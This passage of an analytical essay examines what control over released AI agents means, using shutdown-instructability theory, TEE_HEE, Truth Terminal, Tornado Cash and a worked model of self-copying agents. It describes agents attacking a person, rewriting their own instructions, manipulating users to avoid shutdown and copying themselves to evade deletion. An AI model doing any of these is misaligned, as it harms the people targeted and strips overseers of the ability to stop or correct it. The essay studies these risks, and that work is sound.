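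Sometimes several parties can stop an agent, and each waits for another to do it. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose each of n parties gains b if somebody stops the agent, and whoever acts loses k, which is less than b. If all parties act with the same probability and none can do better by changing it, each holds back with probability (k/b)^(1/(n−1)). The chance that nobody acts is (k/b)^(n/(n−1)). If k is a fifth of b, this chance is 4% for two parties and about 12% for four. In this model, adding parties who could stop the agent makes it more likely that nobody will, even though each of them passes the capacity test.

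A group may also have no way of making decisions. The model providers might have stopped MJ Rathbun if they had decided to as a group, but they had no obvious vote, committee or contract for making that decision. They were in much the same position as Lehrer's man, since they might have succeeded if they had tried but could not try together. So G should be a person, or a body with a procedure for making decisions. If the procedure is slow, it makes sense to measure the time from when somebody first calls for a stop rather than from the vote.

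### Knowing how and holding the credentials

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the general ability to do something from the specific ability, which also requires being in a position to do it now. In its example, a trained tennis player has the specific ability to serve when standing at the service line with a racquet and a ball, but only the general ability when miles from a court with no racquet.

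Many people know how to shut down an OpenClaw agent, but as far as anyone knows, only MJ Rathbun's operator held the login for the machine it ran on. The capacity test requires this specific ability, because the question is what would happen if G decided at time t to stop the agent. An engineer who built a company's agent and then left the company fails the test if her password no longer works, even though she knows more than anyone about how to stop the agent.

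Someone can also have the credentials without knowing how to stop the agent. An operator may have followed an installation guide a year ago and forgotten which server she rented. She may fail if d is an hour, but if d is two days, she has time to find the invoice and read the instructions. A longer delay can turn general ability into specific ability, as it can for someone who needs three days to recover a lost password.

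Some abilities work only in a narrow range of conditions. Suppose an operator can shut down her agent only from an office computer, which she can reach forty hours a week. If d, the time allowed for stopping the agent, is a few minutes, she can stop it in time at eleven on a Tuesday morning but not at midnight. At a random moment, the chance that she can stop it is 40/168, or about 24%.

The operator also has to know which agent to stop. Shambaugh's appeal to OpenClaw users implied that the operator might not have realised the agent in the news was hers. Such an operator would succeed if she decided to stop "my coding agent", but she would not know how to begin stopping "the agent that attacked Shambaugh".

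An off switch can pass inspection and still fail to stop the agent. Suppose an agent would copy itself to another server whenever it detected a shutdown command. An inspector who tested the switch with the agent absent would find it in perfect order. Philosophers who study dispositions call a similar case "finking". Their example is a fragile crystal glass that would not break if struck, because it would turn to steel just before anything hit it. The capacity test correctly implies that the operator cannot stop this agent, because the test concerns what would happen after the operator decided to use the switch.

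### Standby control

Frankfurt's coasting driver has working brakes and is awake and ready to use them. This kind of position can be called standby control, where a party interferes only if things go wrong. The term comes from the political philosopher Philip Pettit (2024), who writes in a handout for a talk on democracy that citizens can control the conduct of government "on an active or standby basis".

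A lifeguard has standby control of a swimming pool, even if she goes all summer without entering the water. An Olympic swimmer asleep beside the pool could rescue a drowning child just as well if he decided to, but parents wouldn't leave their children in his care, because he isn't paying attention or ready to act. Attention here means that the lifeguard learns of trouble in time to intervene, and readiness means that she will then do so without needing persuasion.

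The difference shows up in the arithmetic. Suppose an agent starts to do harm. The probability that its operator stops it in time is:

P(notices) × P(decides to stop it, having noticed) × P(succeeds, having decided)

The capacity test covers only whether an operator's attempt to stop the agent would succeed. It leaves out whether she would notice a problem in time and act on it. If she notices half of the problems in time, acts on 40% of those and succeeds in 99% of her attempts, she stops about 20% of all problems. A perfect off switch would raise that share by only 0.2 percentage points, while acting on 80% of the problems she noticed would double it to about 40%.

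MJ Rathbun's operator was somewhat attentive, since the agent itself reported the negative feedback on its attack, but seems not to have been ready to stop it. Turning off the machine would have taken minutes, but the operator left it running for six more days. The operator may also have thought that nothing had gone wrong and that the experiment was becoming more interesting. Standby control protects other people only to the extent that the person on standby cares what happens to them.

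Someone who is asleep can have standby control of an agent if an alarm would wake them. A user whose agent is buying air tickets could require a loud alert and a ten-minute wait for a veto before any purchase over $300. This makes standby control more practical than constant steering for products with millions of users. But the alert has to come from something the agent cannot silence, and the user has to be willing to get up.

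### Carey and Everitt's definitions

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) describe mathematically what a person needs to control whether an AI system shuts down. Their running example is a highly capable chatbot trained to keep people talking. It could avoid being shut down by steering the conversation so that the user never asks it to shut down, or by opening a new chat window after the user asks.

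In the model, the AI first makes a decision, D₁, which may influence the human. The human then makes a request, H, where H = 0 means "shut down". The AI then makes a second decision, D₂, about whether to comply. The variable S is 0 if the AI and any agents it has created have shut down. U measures how good the outcome is for the human, with zero as neutral.

Carey and Everitt call an AI's policy "shutdown instructable" if it meets these conditions:

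- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If the human requests a shutdown, the AI and its subagents certainly shut down.
- Vigilance: if E[U | what the human observes] < E[U with shutdown | what the human observes], then H = 0. The human requests a shutdown whenever letting the AI continue has a lower expected value than stopping it. The AI's policy has to ensure that this holds with probability one.
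- Caution: E[U with shutdown] ≥ 0. Shutting the AI down would not, on average, leave the human below the neutral level.

Obedience is close to the capacity test with p at 100%. The "do" sets the request to "shut down" in the model, whatever the human would have chosen. Carey and Everitt also define a weaker kind of obedience, in which the AI only has to comply with requests the human makes. If an operator never asked for a shutdown, every agent would meet that weaker condition, including one that would have ignored the request.

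The caution condition deals with an agent that makes itself indispensable. Suppose a small firm runs all its orders through an agent. Letting the agent continue has an expected value of −40 for the owner, but switching it off would bring −100 because the firm would lose the orders. A vigilant owner can let it run, since −40 is better than −100, and an obedient agent then gets no order to stop. The owner still ends up below the neutral level of zero. Caution rules this agent out because switching it off would also leave the owner below zero.

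Together, the conditions guarantee that the human's expected utility is at least zero. When continuing would be worse than shutting down, the vigilant human asks for a shutdown and the obedient AI complies. So the AI continues only when that is at least as good as shutting down. The human's expected utility is therefore at least that of always shutting down, which is zero or higher by the caution condition.

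Unlike an earlier model of the off switch, Carey and Everitt's model allows any pattern of human behavior, including irrational behavior. But vigilance is a strict requirement because the expected values depend on the AI's actual policy, including what it will do later. A conscientious operator who misjudges the agent can therefore fail to be vigilant. Someone can meet the condition by always requesting a shutdown, but then the agent is useless. Carey and Everitt accept that the approach needs constant supervision, which may be impractical. They also treat shutdown instructability as a joint property of an agent and a particular human, so the same program can have it with one operator but not another.

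MJ Rathbun was probably obedient to its operator in this sense, if turning off the machine counts as a request to shut down. Vigilance is harder to judge because U is the operator's own utility. If the operator enjoyed the scandal more than they minded the harm, leaving the agent on may have been the right choice by their own standards, and they may have been vigilant the whole time. The agent was not obedient to Shambaugh, since nothing guaranteed that it would shut down when he asked.

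Carey and Everitt discuss an alternative called "shutdown alignment" for agents that nobody supervises. A shutdown-aligned AI shuts down whenever continuing would be worse for the human, whether or not the human asks it to. With caution added, this gives the same guarantee about expected utility, and it seems well suited to an agent whose operator is away.

However, it gives the human less control. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, a chatbot manipulates its user, works out what the user really values and then does the opposite of what the user instructs. The chatbot shuts down when it should, but it would fail a user who came to care simply about being obeyed. Carey and Everitt prove that, as long as people remain vigilant, a policy still serves them after such changes of mind if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. An agent that reliably does what is good for its operator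 may therefore still fail the capacity test.

### What a stop may cost

If G can be all the world's governments and there is no limit on the cost c, practically every agent is under control by the capacity test. Governments could order internet providers to disconnect their customers and data centres to cut the power, which would stop MJ Rathbun and almost any other agent.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) grade loss of control by how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps only with great sacrifices. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as when humanity dies out. A test that sets no limit on what stopping an agent may require would count bounded cases as under control, and an agent would fail it only when it was too late for anyone to act on the result.

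The obvious reply is to limit how much stopping the agent may cost, which is the purpose of c. Nobody can disconnect the internet for $1,000, so if c is set at that amount, the possibility of disconnecting it no longer shows that anyone controls MJ Rathbun. This answers the objection, but someone still has to choose the value of c.

A fixed sum such as a million dollars is trivial for Meta and out of reach for most people who run an agent at home. Letting the ceiling rise with the harm that a stop would prevent reflects the fact that it is worth paying more to prevent more harm, but it gets the classification backwards. An agent about to do $10 billion of damage would count as under control if stopping it cost $5 billion, while one about to do $1,000 of damage would count as out of control if stopping it cost $5,000.

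Stix and colleagues separate bounded loss of control from mere "deviation" by the level of economic damage at which the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies already treat an event as national in scale. An established figure is harder to adjust to suit a particular case. However, they use economic damage as a proxy for both how severe an event is and how hard it is to interrupt. By this measure, an agent that did enormous damage but that anyone could switch off in a minute would be hard to tell apart from one that did the same damage and resisted every attempt to stop it.

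The value of c should also include losses to people other than whoever stops the agent. GitHub could have ended MJ Rathbun's activity there by closing the whole site for a day. GitHub would have lost a lot, and the developers who rely on it would probably have lost more. Leaving out the developers' losses would make such a drastic measure seem less harmful than it is.

Carey and Everitt's neutral level suggests measuring the harm of stopping an agent against people's situation before its release. The lost profit of the operator with $50,000 of RATHBUN coins would then not count as harm, because the coins would not have existed without the agent. Carey and Everitt give an agent that runs an electricity network as a case where a direct switch-off may be dangerous. Cutting it off would count as harm, because people who had power before the agent arrived would lose it.

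Even with this baseline, the result can change over time. An agent that handles a company's invoices costs little to stop in its first month, because the clerks who used to do the work are still there. Three years later, the clerks have left and nobody remembers the old system. Stopping the agent could then cost more than the ceiling, even though the agent and its off switch have not changed.

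## Agents released so that their makers cannot interfere

An agent's operator might want to be able to stop it, change what it does next, or get back the accounts and money it has been using. A person can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, a driver whose brakes have failed can steer the car but not stop it. A company that resets a dismissed employee's password gets its mailbox back, but the employee can go on writing letters.

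The capacity test can therefore cover three abilities:

- Steering: if a named party decided to change what the agent does, the agent would keep running but behave differently, in the way that party intended.
- Stopping: if the party decided to end the agent's activity, the activity would end.
- Recovering: if the party decided to take back an account or wallet, it would get access and could lock the agent out.

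MJ Rathbun's operator could apparently rewrite the agent's instructions, turn off its machine and log in to its accounts. In October 2024, the developers of an agent called TEE_HEE deliberately kept the power to stop it but gave up nearly all other control over it for a week.

### TEE_HEE

TEE_HEE was an AI agent that posted on X and could send and receive the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Its makers came from Nous Research, an AI company, and Teleport, a project linked to the cryptocurrency research group Flashbots. It went live on 29 October 2024, according to Phala's *truth of AI Agent*. The agent was modest, and its makers had it tweet every 30 minutes.

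The agent's makers wanted to prove that no human was writing its tweets. In its account of the experiment, Nous Research calls this the "mechanical turk problem", after the eighteenth-century chess machine with a man hidden inside. Anyone who has the password to an agent's account can post as the agent, and its followers cannot tell. The makers thought a promise not to interfere would not solve this, because people cannot choose to forget a password they have seen.

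The makers arranged never to see the account's password. They ran the agent in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed-off part of a processor whose contents even the machine's administrator cannot read or alter. Inside the TEE, the program generated a new password for the account and the key to the agent's wallet. It also closed the other ways into the account. The agent's loop and memory were inside the TEE too, so the makers could not edit them.

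The hardware also produces a signed certificate that identifies the software running inside it. An outsider can compare the certificate with the published code to confirm that this program, and no human, holds the password. This is better evidence than a promise, but it depends on someone doing the comparison. Some of the links needed for that are still "TODO" placeholders in the makers' post.

The certificate does not show that TEE_HEE was free of human influence. Its makers wrote the program, and the language model ran outside the sealed area. The agent reached the model through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to models, and the makers acknowledged that they were trusting OpenRouter to do this faithfully. If OpenRouter had sent back text other than the model's, TEE_HEE would presumably have posted it, so someone may have been able to steer the agent during the week when its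 makers could not.

The makers put two limits on the experiment. Seven days after launch, the program would release the account's credentials to them, so they could take the account back or give it to another AI. They could also cut the power at any time, because the agent ran on a single machine.

| Test, applied to the makers | Before day seven | After day seven |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise test | Out of control | Out of control, unless they used the credentials to correct it |
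| Capacity to steer | Fail | Partial: they could delete its posts but not change the sealed program |
| Capacity to stop | Pass | Pass |
| Capacity to recover the account | Fail | Pass |

The "partial" result depends on whether deleting a post counts as steering. Deletion is a kind of veto, but it comes after people have read the post. Any money in the wallet may have stayed out of reach, because Nous Research describes the release of the account's credentials but says the wallet's key never leaves the sealed area.

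The result also depends on how much time the test allows. On day *t*, the makers had to wait 7 − *t* days to recover the account. If the test allows a week, they could recover it in time from the start, but if it allows an hour, they could do so only in the last hour. A bank that puts a time lock on its vault is in a similar position every night, yet few people would say that the bank has lost control of it. The lock also protects the staff, since there is no point in threatening someone who cannot open the door. Similarly, nobody could have bribed or threatened TEE_HEE's makers into posting from its account that week.

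But a delay that is harmless for a vault may be serious for someone the agent has injured. Suppose TEE_HEE had falsely accused a dentist of poisoning a patient on day two. The makers could have prevented further accusations by cutting the power within minutes, but they could not have deleted the first one until day seven. The program had to be running that day to release the credentials, so unless the machine had kept a protected copy, the makers might have had to choose between stopping the agent and recovering its account. The dentist would have done better to complain to X, which could have removed the post without anyone's password.

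### Truth Terminal

TEE_HEE's makers contrasted it with Truth Terminal, a better-known agent on X. They wrote that Truth Terminal might have "a very freedom-loving parent", but that outsiders could not verify this. Andy Ayrey, an AI researcher and performance artist, made Truth Terminal by training Llama, a model anyone can download, on his conversations with Anthropic's Claude. He gave it an X account in July 2024.

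The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent the agent, Truth Terminal, $50,000 in bitcoin. Its posts promoted a joke religion that two copies of Claude had invented, and a still unidentified person created a cryptocurrency called GOAT in the religion's honour. The agent's wallet received about 1.93 million of the coins. When the price reached 52 cents, they were worth just over a million dollars on paper, and Truth Terminal became known as the first AI agent millionaire. Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), in *Truth Terminal*, describe it as an autonomous chatbot that produces its posts independently.

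Ayrey himself describes a much larger role. He told Lazar (2024), in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again)*, that Truth Terminal could post anything except racism, which he filtered out, and that he chose which posts it replied to. In CIP's interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he explained that he selects "branches" of the model's output, finds the parts that stand out and generates more text from there. He also told Blake Dodge, for a 2025 Pirate Wires profile, that he did not let the agent tweet some material. By then he had built a filter to reduce its dealings with cryptocurrency promoters, who had besieged it. The agent had once tweeted about a coin because an account threatened to throw it in a bathtub with a microwave.

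In October 2024, however, Ayrey said that Truth Terminal wrote all the tweets itself and that he put no information into its prompts, according to ChainCatcher. These accounts are compatible, since someone can heavily steer what a model writes just by choosing among its outputs. If the model offers four continuations of a post at each of five steps, and Ayrey picks one each time, he is choosing among 4⁵, or 1,024, possible posts, all written by the model. Nobody has published how many choices he makes for a typical post.

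Nearly all of this evidence comes from Ayrey, but the parts about filtering and selecting are more credible because they went against his interests. He held 1.25 million GOAT, and the coin's appeal depended partly on the agent being real, so he had little reason to exaggerate his own role. Lazar recounts that the price plummeted when someone took a spelling mistake as a sign that a human was writing the posts.

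On this evidence, Truth Terminal passes the exercise test, at least for the posts that Ayrey vetted. He reads the output, decides whether it should be posted and sometimes blocks it. He could also steer the agent, stop it and recover what it used. In the same October statement, he said he managed its wallet. People had been trying to trick the agent into sending them money, which Lazar thought pointless because the agent "can only act through Ayrey". According to the blog amistrongeryet, Ayrey had presumably created the wallet, since the bot had no means of opening one.

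Ayrey has talked about giving up control, but he had not done so in 2024. TEE_HEE attracted less money, but its makers had given up much more control in its first week.

### A foundation for Truth Terminal

In January 2025 Ayrey announced that he had set up a foundation to hold Truth Terminal's wallets and intellectual property. According to CoinGape's *GOAT Price Pumps 16% As Truth Terminal Dumps FARTCOIN For Goatseus Maximus* (2025), he had assembled a council of "highly ethical humans" to act as its agents and advocates. He compared the arrangement to a guardianship or conservatorship, in which one person manages the affairs of another who cannot, and called it a short-term solution. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025) reports that the final aim was to make Truth Terminal an autonomous entity.

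The foundation changes who controls the money more than whether anyone does. If its human custodians can refuse a payment, they now pass the capacity test that Ayrey used to pass. Early signs suggest that people were still making the decisions. That January, Ayrey and a finance committee considered how to manage the wallet without disrupting the market. They accepted an anonymous buyer's offer for part of the agent's holding of another coin, Fartcoin, and put some of the proceeds into GOAT. Ayrey could also keep vetting the agent's posts, whoever owned the wallet.

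A fully autonomous entity would be different, but how different depends on its rules. Dodge reports that Truth Terminal has repeatedly offered to give Ayrey all its coin money. A guardian could decline on its behalf, as a guardian might if a child tried to give away an inheritance. If the foundation's rules instead obliged the custodians to carry out whatever the model decided, they would still hold the keys to the wallet and could refuse to make the transfer, but only by breaking the rules. TEE_HEE's makers, by contrast, may have had every right to the account but could not log in.

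Custodians who hold the keys pass the capacity test even if they have promised never to use them. That seems right for judging whether someone could prevent a disaster, since people break promises in emergencies. But the chance that custodians might break this one is a risk to anyone whose money depends on it. TEE_HEE's makers wanted followers to be able to rely on the agent's independence, and a promise that people can break is not enough for that.

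### Software that nobody can change or stop

Unlike TEE_HEE and Truth Terminal, some smart contracts have no off switch. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that runs automatically when someone meets its terms. A blockchain is a record that many computers maintain together. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* (2025) distinguishes mutable contracts, which their operators can update or disconnect, from immutable ones, which nobody can alter.

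In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, a US appeals court had to decide the legal consequences of nobody being able to control a program. The service Tornado Cash mixes cryptocurrency from many users to make payments hard to trace. The Treasury Department's sanctions office sanctioned it for allegedly helping criminals, including North Korean ones, launder money. The office relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the government block certain "property". Users of the service sued, arguing that its immutable contracts were not property.

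The Treasury won in the district court, which found that the contracts were property and that the organisation running Tornado Cash had an interest in them because they brought it revenue, according to BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*. The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed on 26 November 2024. Greenberg Traurig's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* (2024) reports that the court accepted that criminals might use the service, but held that the immutable contracts could not be property because no one can own them or exclude others from using them. 600 Camp's *What is “property”?* (2024) summarises the court's reasoning that nobody, including the contracts' creators, could own or control them because nobody could change or remove them.

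The district court's reasoning linked the code to an organisation that profited from it, while the appeals court's reasoning depended on whether anyone could control it. This disagreement matters beyond sanctions because an AI agent's maker might likewise give up every means of steering or stopping it and still collect the money it earns. The ruling does not settle whether such a maker would be responsible for the agent, since it interpreted one word in one statute and concerned the code, not the conduct of the people who wrote it.

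An immutable contract fails every version of the capacity test for its creators, because they cannot steer it, stop it or take it back. It also fails the exercise test, since nobody can correct it. The people who run the blockchain's computers could in principle agree to shut down the whole network, but that would also stop every other contract on it.

Unlike an AI agent, a smart contract runs only when someone uses it, and it applies fixed rules that anyone can read in advance. People can therefore predict what it will do, even though they cannot prevent it. An agent like MJ Rathbun is hard to predict, and once the off switch is gone, it is also hard to stop.

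Moving an agent onto a blockchain would also be difficult. Language models need far more computing power than a blockchain can reasonably provide, so the model would have to run on ordinary machines that somebody could turn off. Nous Research also points out that exclusive ownership of an account requires private storage, while most blockchains are public. An immutable contract has no off switch, but it cannot easily store a password privately. TEE_HEE could do so, but it depended on one power cable. An agent that ran on sealed hardware held by many different parties could have both advantages, but TEE_HEE's makers said that theirs was not distributed in this way.

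TEE_HEE would have been a poor candidate for the treatment that Tornado Cash received in *Van Loon*, because its makers could disconnect it, which puts it closer to a mutable contract, and because it could exclude everyone else from its account. Its makers define true property as what one can "independently defend", which resembles the court's concern with exclusion. But the court was asking whether any owner could keep others out, and nothing in its ruling supports the makers' claim that a program could be the owner.

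### Whether control given away is lost

TEE_HEE's makers could have gone further by putting the agent on sealed machines in a dozen countries, setting no date for releasing the credentials, and making sure that nobody, including themselves, could stop it. If a month later it accused the dentist of poisoning a patient, and repeated the accusation every 30 minutes, the makers would not be surprised that they could not intervene, because they had intended to make intervention impossible. It would still be unclear whether they had lost control of the agent or only given up control.

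One position is that loss has to be involuntary. Someone who gives her coat to a friend has not lost it. The best argument for applying this to agents is that loss and surrender call for different remedies. If an agent escapes from people who were trying to contain it, their safeguards have failed and need to be improved. If its makers set it free on purpose, the safeguards may have worked until someone chose to remove them, and better safeguards will not help if people choose to remove those too. Calling both cases "loss of control" may also make a deliberate release sound like an accident.

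This position helps the dentist by directing attention to the people who made that decision. They cannot say that the agent got away from them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's drunk driver is responsible even though he cannot control the car, and the makers are in a worse position because, unlike him, they gave up control on purpose. But the dentist's complaint about the agent would then depend on what its makers intended, which may be hard to find out if they are anonymous, like MJ Rathbun's operator. People can also give up some control deliberately and lose more than they intended. If the real TEE_HEE had failed to release its credentials on day seven, its makers would have surrendered the account for a week and lost it from then on, although nothing visible would have changed that day.

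Others would say that any change from having control to not having it is a loss. People usually speak about companies this way. A founder who sells most of her shares loses control of the company, even if she planned the sale and is happy with the price. The best argument for this position is that the change marks the last moment when somebody could have prevented what followed. The change can also often be dated from records, without guessing at motives.

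"Loss of control" can naturally cover a deliberate surrender, because control is an ability, and a person can lose an ability by choice. Someone who throws her house keys into the sea has thrown them away rather than lost them, but she has lost the ability to open her front door. The example of the coat seems to count against this use, but a coat, like the keys, is an object. Writers who mean only involuntary loss can specify that.

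Under this position, the dentist can identify when control ended and who had it until then, and she can ask why they gave it up. The position works less well if nobody ever controlled the running agent. Suppose one group releases an agent that nobody can stop once it starts, and another releases an identical agent but keeps an off switch for a week before destroying it. Strictly, only the second group lost control of a running agent, although the dentist would be no better off with the first group's agent. A defender can reply that the first group controlled the program until they launched it. That is reasonable, but it counts control over unreleased code as control over the agent.

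The definition also has to specify whose control has ended. When Ayrey hands Truth Terminal's wallet to a foundation, he may lose control of it, but the custodians gain control. Likewise, when the founder sells her shares, the company has a new owner. The dentist is in trouble because the makers gave up control of the agent and nobody else gained it.

The remaining position is that an agent is out of control if nobody can control it now, whatever the reason. A firefighter needs to know whether a fire is spreading before she needs to know whether somebody lit it on purpose. Likewise, the dentist first needs to know whether anyone can stop the accusations, and the answer doesn't depend on how the agent became unstoppable. The reasoning in *Van Loon* is similar, since it depended on whether anyone could control the contracts, not on whether their creators had meant to give up control.

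This view offers little help when the dentist asks who should pay for the damage. By then the makers have no more control over the agent than she has, so looking only at present control does not distinguish them from her. The view also counts things that nobody ever controlled, such as the weather, so "out of control" suits it better than "loss of control". If a court held people responsible only for agents they could still control, anyone planning to release a harmful one would have a good reason to give up their means of controlling it first.

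## How an agent left alone becomes one that cannot be stopped

TEE_HEE's makers chose to give up control. An operator who merely ignores her agent can also lose the ability to stop it, without ever deciding to. While she still has the means to stop it, the agent is out of control under the exercise test but not under the capacity test. Once she has lost them, it is out of control under both.

### Controllability

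Control engineers call a system controllable if some input would bring it to the desired state, whether or not anyone applies that input. Rudolf Kalman first formalised the idea in 1960, according to IEEE's *Controllability*. His *On the General Theory of Control Systems* describes a system by its state, the smallest set of numbers that lets someone predict its future behavior. A state is controllable if some series of inputs would take the system from that state to zero in a finite time, which can be longer for some states than for others.

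A system can respond to every input and still not be fully controllable. In one of Kalman's examples, a single input drives two identical parts but cannot control some of the differences between them. One dial that heats two identical rooms has the same limitation, because turning it warms both rooms equally. An operator who can only send the same message to every copy of an agent would have this problem if she wanted to correct just one.

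Neither controllability nor the capacity test depends on whether anyone is actually intervening. Controllability requires only that a suitable input exists. A safe whose owner has forgotten the combination is controllable in roughly this sense, since some series of turns would open it. The capacity test also requires a named party who would find the right input in time.

The basic definition allows inputs of any strength, but real operators have limits. Kalman's result for limited inputs depends on whether the system grows when left alone. If it does not grow, a limited input can eventually bring it to zero from any state. For example, an operator who can delete 50 copies of an agent a day can remove 10,000 copies in 200 days, as long as the copies do not multiply. If the system does grow by itself, a limited input can bring it to zero only from a bounded set of states.

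### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose an agent copies itself onto other machines, and the number of copies grows by 10% a day from 5. Its operator is not watching. If she came back, she could find and delete 50 copies a day. Until she does, the number of copies on day *t* is 5 × 1.1^t. Once she starts deleting, it follows

> n(t+1) = 1.1 n(t) − 50

She makes progress only if she deletes more copies than the agent adds, which means that 0.1n must be less than 50, so n must be less than 500. At exactly 500 copies, she deletes 50 a day and the agent adds 50 a day, and the number never changes. On either side of 500, the distance from it grows by 10% a day, because

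> 500 − n(t+1) = 1.1 × (500 − n(t))

If she starts with n₀ copies, 500 − 1.1^k × (500 − n₀) copies remain after *k* days of deleting. To finish within seven days, she needs 1.1⁷ × (500 − n₀) to be at least 500. Since 1.1⁷ is about 1.949, n₀ can be at most about 243.

| Day | Copies | Time to delete them all, starting that day | Exercise test | Capacity test, seven-day limit | Capacity test, no time limit |
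|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 day | Out of control | Under control | Under control |
| 40 | 226 | 7 days | Out of control | Under control | Under control |
| 41 | 249 | 8 days | Out of control | Out of control | Under control |
| 48 | 485 | 37 days | Out of control | Out of control | Under control |
| 49 | 534 | Never | Out of control | Out of control | Out of control |

The exercise test and the seven-day capacity test give different results through day 40 and the same result from day 41. If the capacity test has no time limit, the results match from day 49. The agent's growth rate does not change on either date. Someone who looked only at the agent's behavior could not tell when it became unstoppable, because that also depends on how many copies the operator could delete.

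The tests can also conflict in the opposite way. If the operator comes back on day 60 and starts deleting copies, she is watching the agent and intervening, which arguably counts as steering. But by then there are about 1,520 copies, and the number rises by about 100 a day despite her deletions.

The dates depend heavily on the growth rate:

| Daily growth | Too late to stop within seven days | Too late to stop at all |
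|---|---|---|
| 5% | Day 84 | Day 109 |
| 10% | Day 41 | Day 49 |
| 20% | Day 20 | Day 22 |

At 20% growth, the operator has only two days between the two dates. Doubling the number of copies she can delete each day helps much less than halving the growth rate. If she could delete 100 a day with growth still at 10%, the dates would move to days 49 and 56, giving her about an extra week.

A real agent's growth rate would probably not stay constant. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a forum post from March 2026, points out that OpenClaw agents differ from one another by only about 50 kilobytes of text, so copying an agent is much easier than copying a language model. If the copies differed slightly, those that spread fastest would make up a growing share of the total, and the average growth rate would rise. The post says this threat had not yet materialised, was probably comparable to a computer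 virus, and would probably be much easier to deal with early.

### How unused capacity decays

In the example, the agent grows while the operator's ability to delete copies stays the same. With most agents, that ability is more likely to shrink while the agent stays the same. Barrett and colleagues similarly describe how gradual damage to a control system eventually leads to a loss of control.

An operator who never logs in may lose her password, or the phone that receives her login codes, without noticing. Meanwhile, the agent's own credentials can keep working. Arrakis Security, which studies the risks of AI agents, examined thousands of its customers' agents over 12 weeks. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* that about 76% of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days but still had their credentials and connections. Some agents run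 only once a quarter, so the 44% that had not run for 180 days are better evidence of neglect. About a quarter of the dormant agents would start in response to a web request from outside the company, without checking who had sent it. A stranger might therefore be able to start an agent whose owner has forgotten how to stop it. Lockouts are a plausible danger, but the study did not measure how many operators had lost their own access.

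Operators also leave. The simplest way of losing control that Chin and colleagues list is that whoever had it ceases to exist, but in companies people more often change jobs. An April 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found that 82% of organisations had AI agents they had not known about, and only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents. Token Security, which sells protection for AI agents, commissioned the survey, so it had an interest in alarming results. A company can still shut down an unknown agent once someone finds it, because the company owns the accounts. But if a hobbyist running an agent on a rented server dies, there may be no colleague to look for the agent, and the hosting company may have no reason to.

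An agent that edits its own instructions, as MJ Rathbun did, can drift away from what its operator wanted. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) ran six agents on a modified version of OpenClaw for about twelve weeks without assigning them tasks. Each agent rewrote the files that described who it was and how it should act, and the system gave those files to the model whenever the agent woke up. The researchers at first set how often the agents woke, but later let the agents change this. An operator who came back to such an agent after three months might find that it had replaced both her instructions and the schedule she set.

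This weakens people's ability to steer an agent more than their ability to stop it. An agent may ignore a request to stop if the request conflicts with its new instructions, but turning off its machine works whatever the instructions are. Masumori and colleagues could halt any of their agents, and saw none of them try to get around the limits on the experiment. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) similarly reports that agents without a task, in 18 runs, treated the limits of their set-up as given. The biggest change in behavior in *OpenLife* seems to have come after the researchers themselves removed OpenClaw's default instruction not to pursue self-preservation and told the agents that they were artificial life. The agents then did much more on their own initiative, though other changes around the same time may have contributed.

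People can also come to depend on an agent until stopping it would be too disruptive, as with the company whose clerks left after an agent took over the invoices. This dependence is easier to reverse than the growth in the example, because the company can hire new clerks if it has a few months. A company can also help prevent it by having its clerks do the invoices by hand one week a year to stay in practice. The evidence that dependence leads to loss of control is mostly theoretical. Barrett and colleagues cite several writers who fear that humanity will slowly lose power as it relies more on AI, but this is a prediction about whole societies rather than a documented case of an operator becoming too dependent on an agent to stop it.

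The capacity to stop an agent can also decay when several parties share it. In the example, suppose a host can remove 30 of the 50 copies a day and a model provider can remove the other 20. Alone, the host can stop the agent only while there are fewer than 300 copies, and the provider only while there are fewer than 200. The provider is too late to stop it alone from day 39 and the host from day 43, but together they can still succeed until day 48. If each waits past day 48 to see whether the other's efforts are enough, the agent will have grown too large for them to stop even together.

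Companies seem to divide responsibility for agents in much this way. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports on a January survey of 228 IT and security professionals. Most of their organisations had agents in core systems, and responsibility for how those agents logged in and what they could reach was fragmented. Agents can add to the problem. Pogorelec describes agents that hand a task to a second agent that has its own credentials, so revoking the first agent's access may leave the task running.

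A joint effort may also need repeating. *Personality Self-Replicators* gives the example of Emotet, a malicious program unrelated to AI agents. In 2021 police forces from eight countries seized its servers and made arrests, but within a year it was spreading again. The post recommends that hosts, model providers and payment companies plan their responses in advance.

### Agents that run out of money

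The growth example leaves out the cost of running an agent. Most released agents do not copy themselves, and many stop when nobody pays for their server or model.

So far, agents have been bad at paying for themselves. Masumori and colleagues gave each of their six agents $600 for its running costs, but none earned enough to keep going, so from 9 May 2026 the researchers paid a basic income of $15 a day. In mid-June one agent sold a book of its essays to a stranger for $5, the first money any of them had earned outside a task the researchers had set.

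Manifund's *Can an AI agent pay for itself?*, a funding application from 2026, describes a similar attempt by one person in Poland. The agent earned $1.11 in a month, less than half a per cent of its server bill, which was about $10 a day. The problem was apparently a lack of customers. The agent made 50 submissions for advertised rewards and had none rejected, but it never sold anything. Its owner then counted 15,155 listings in a registry of services for AI agents, and the median listing made two cents a month. The application covers only one agent, and its owner was asking for money to continue the project, but the result is consistent with *OpenLife*.

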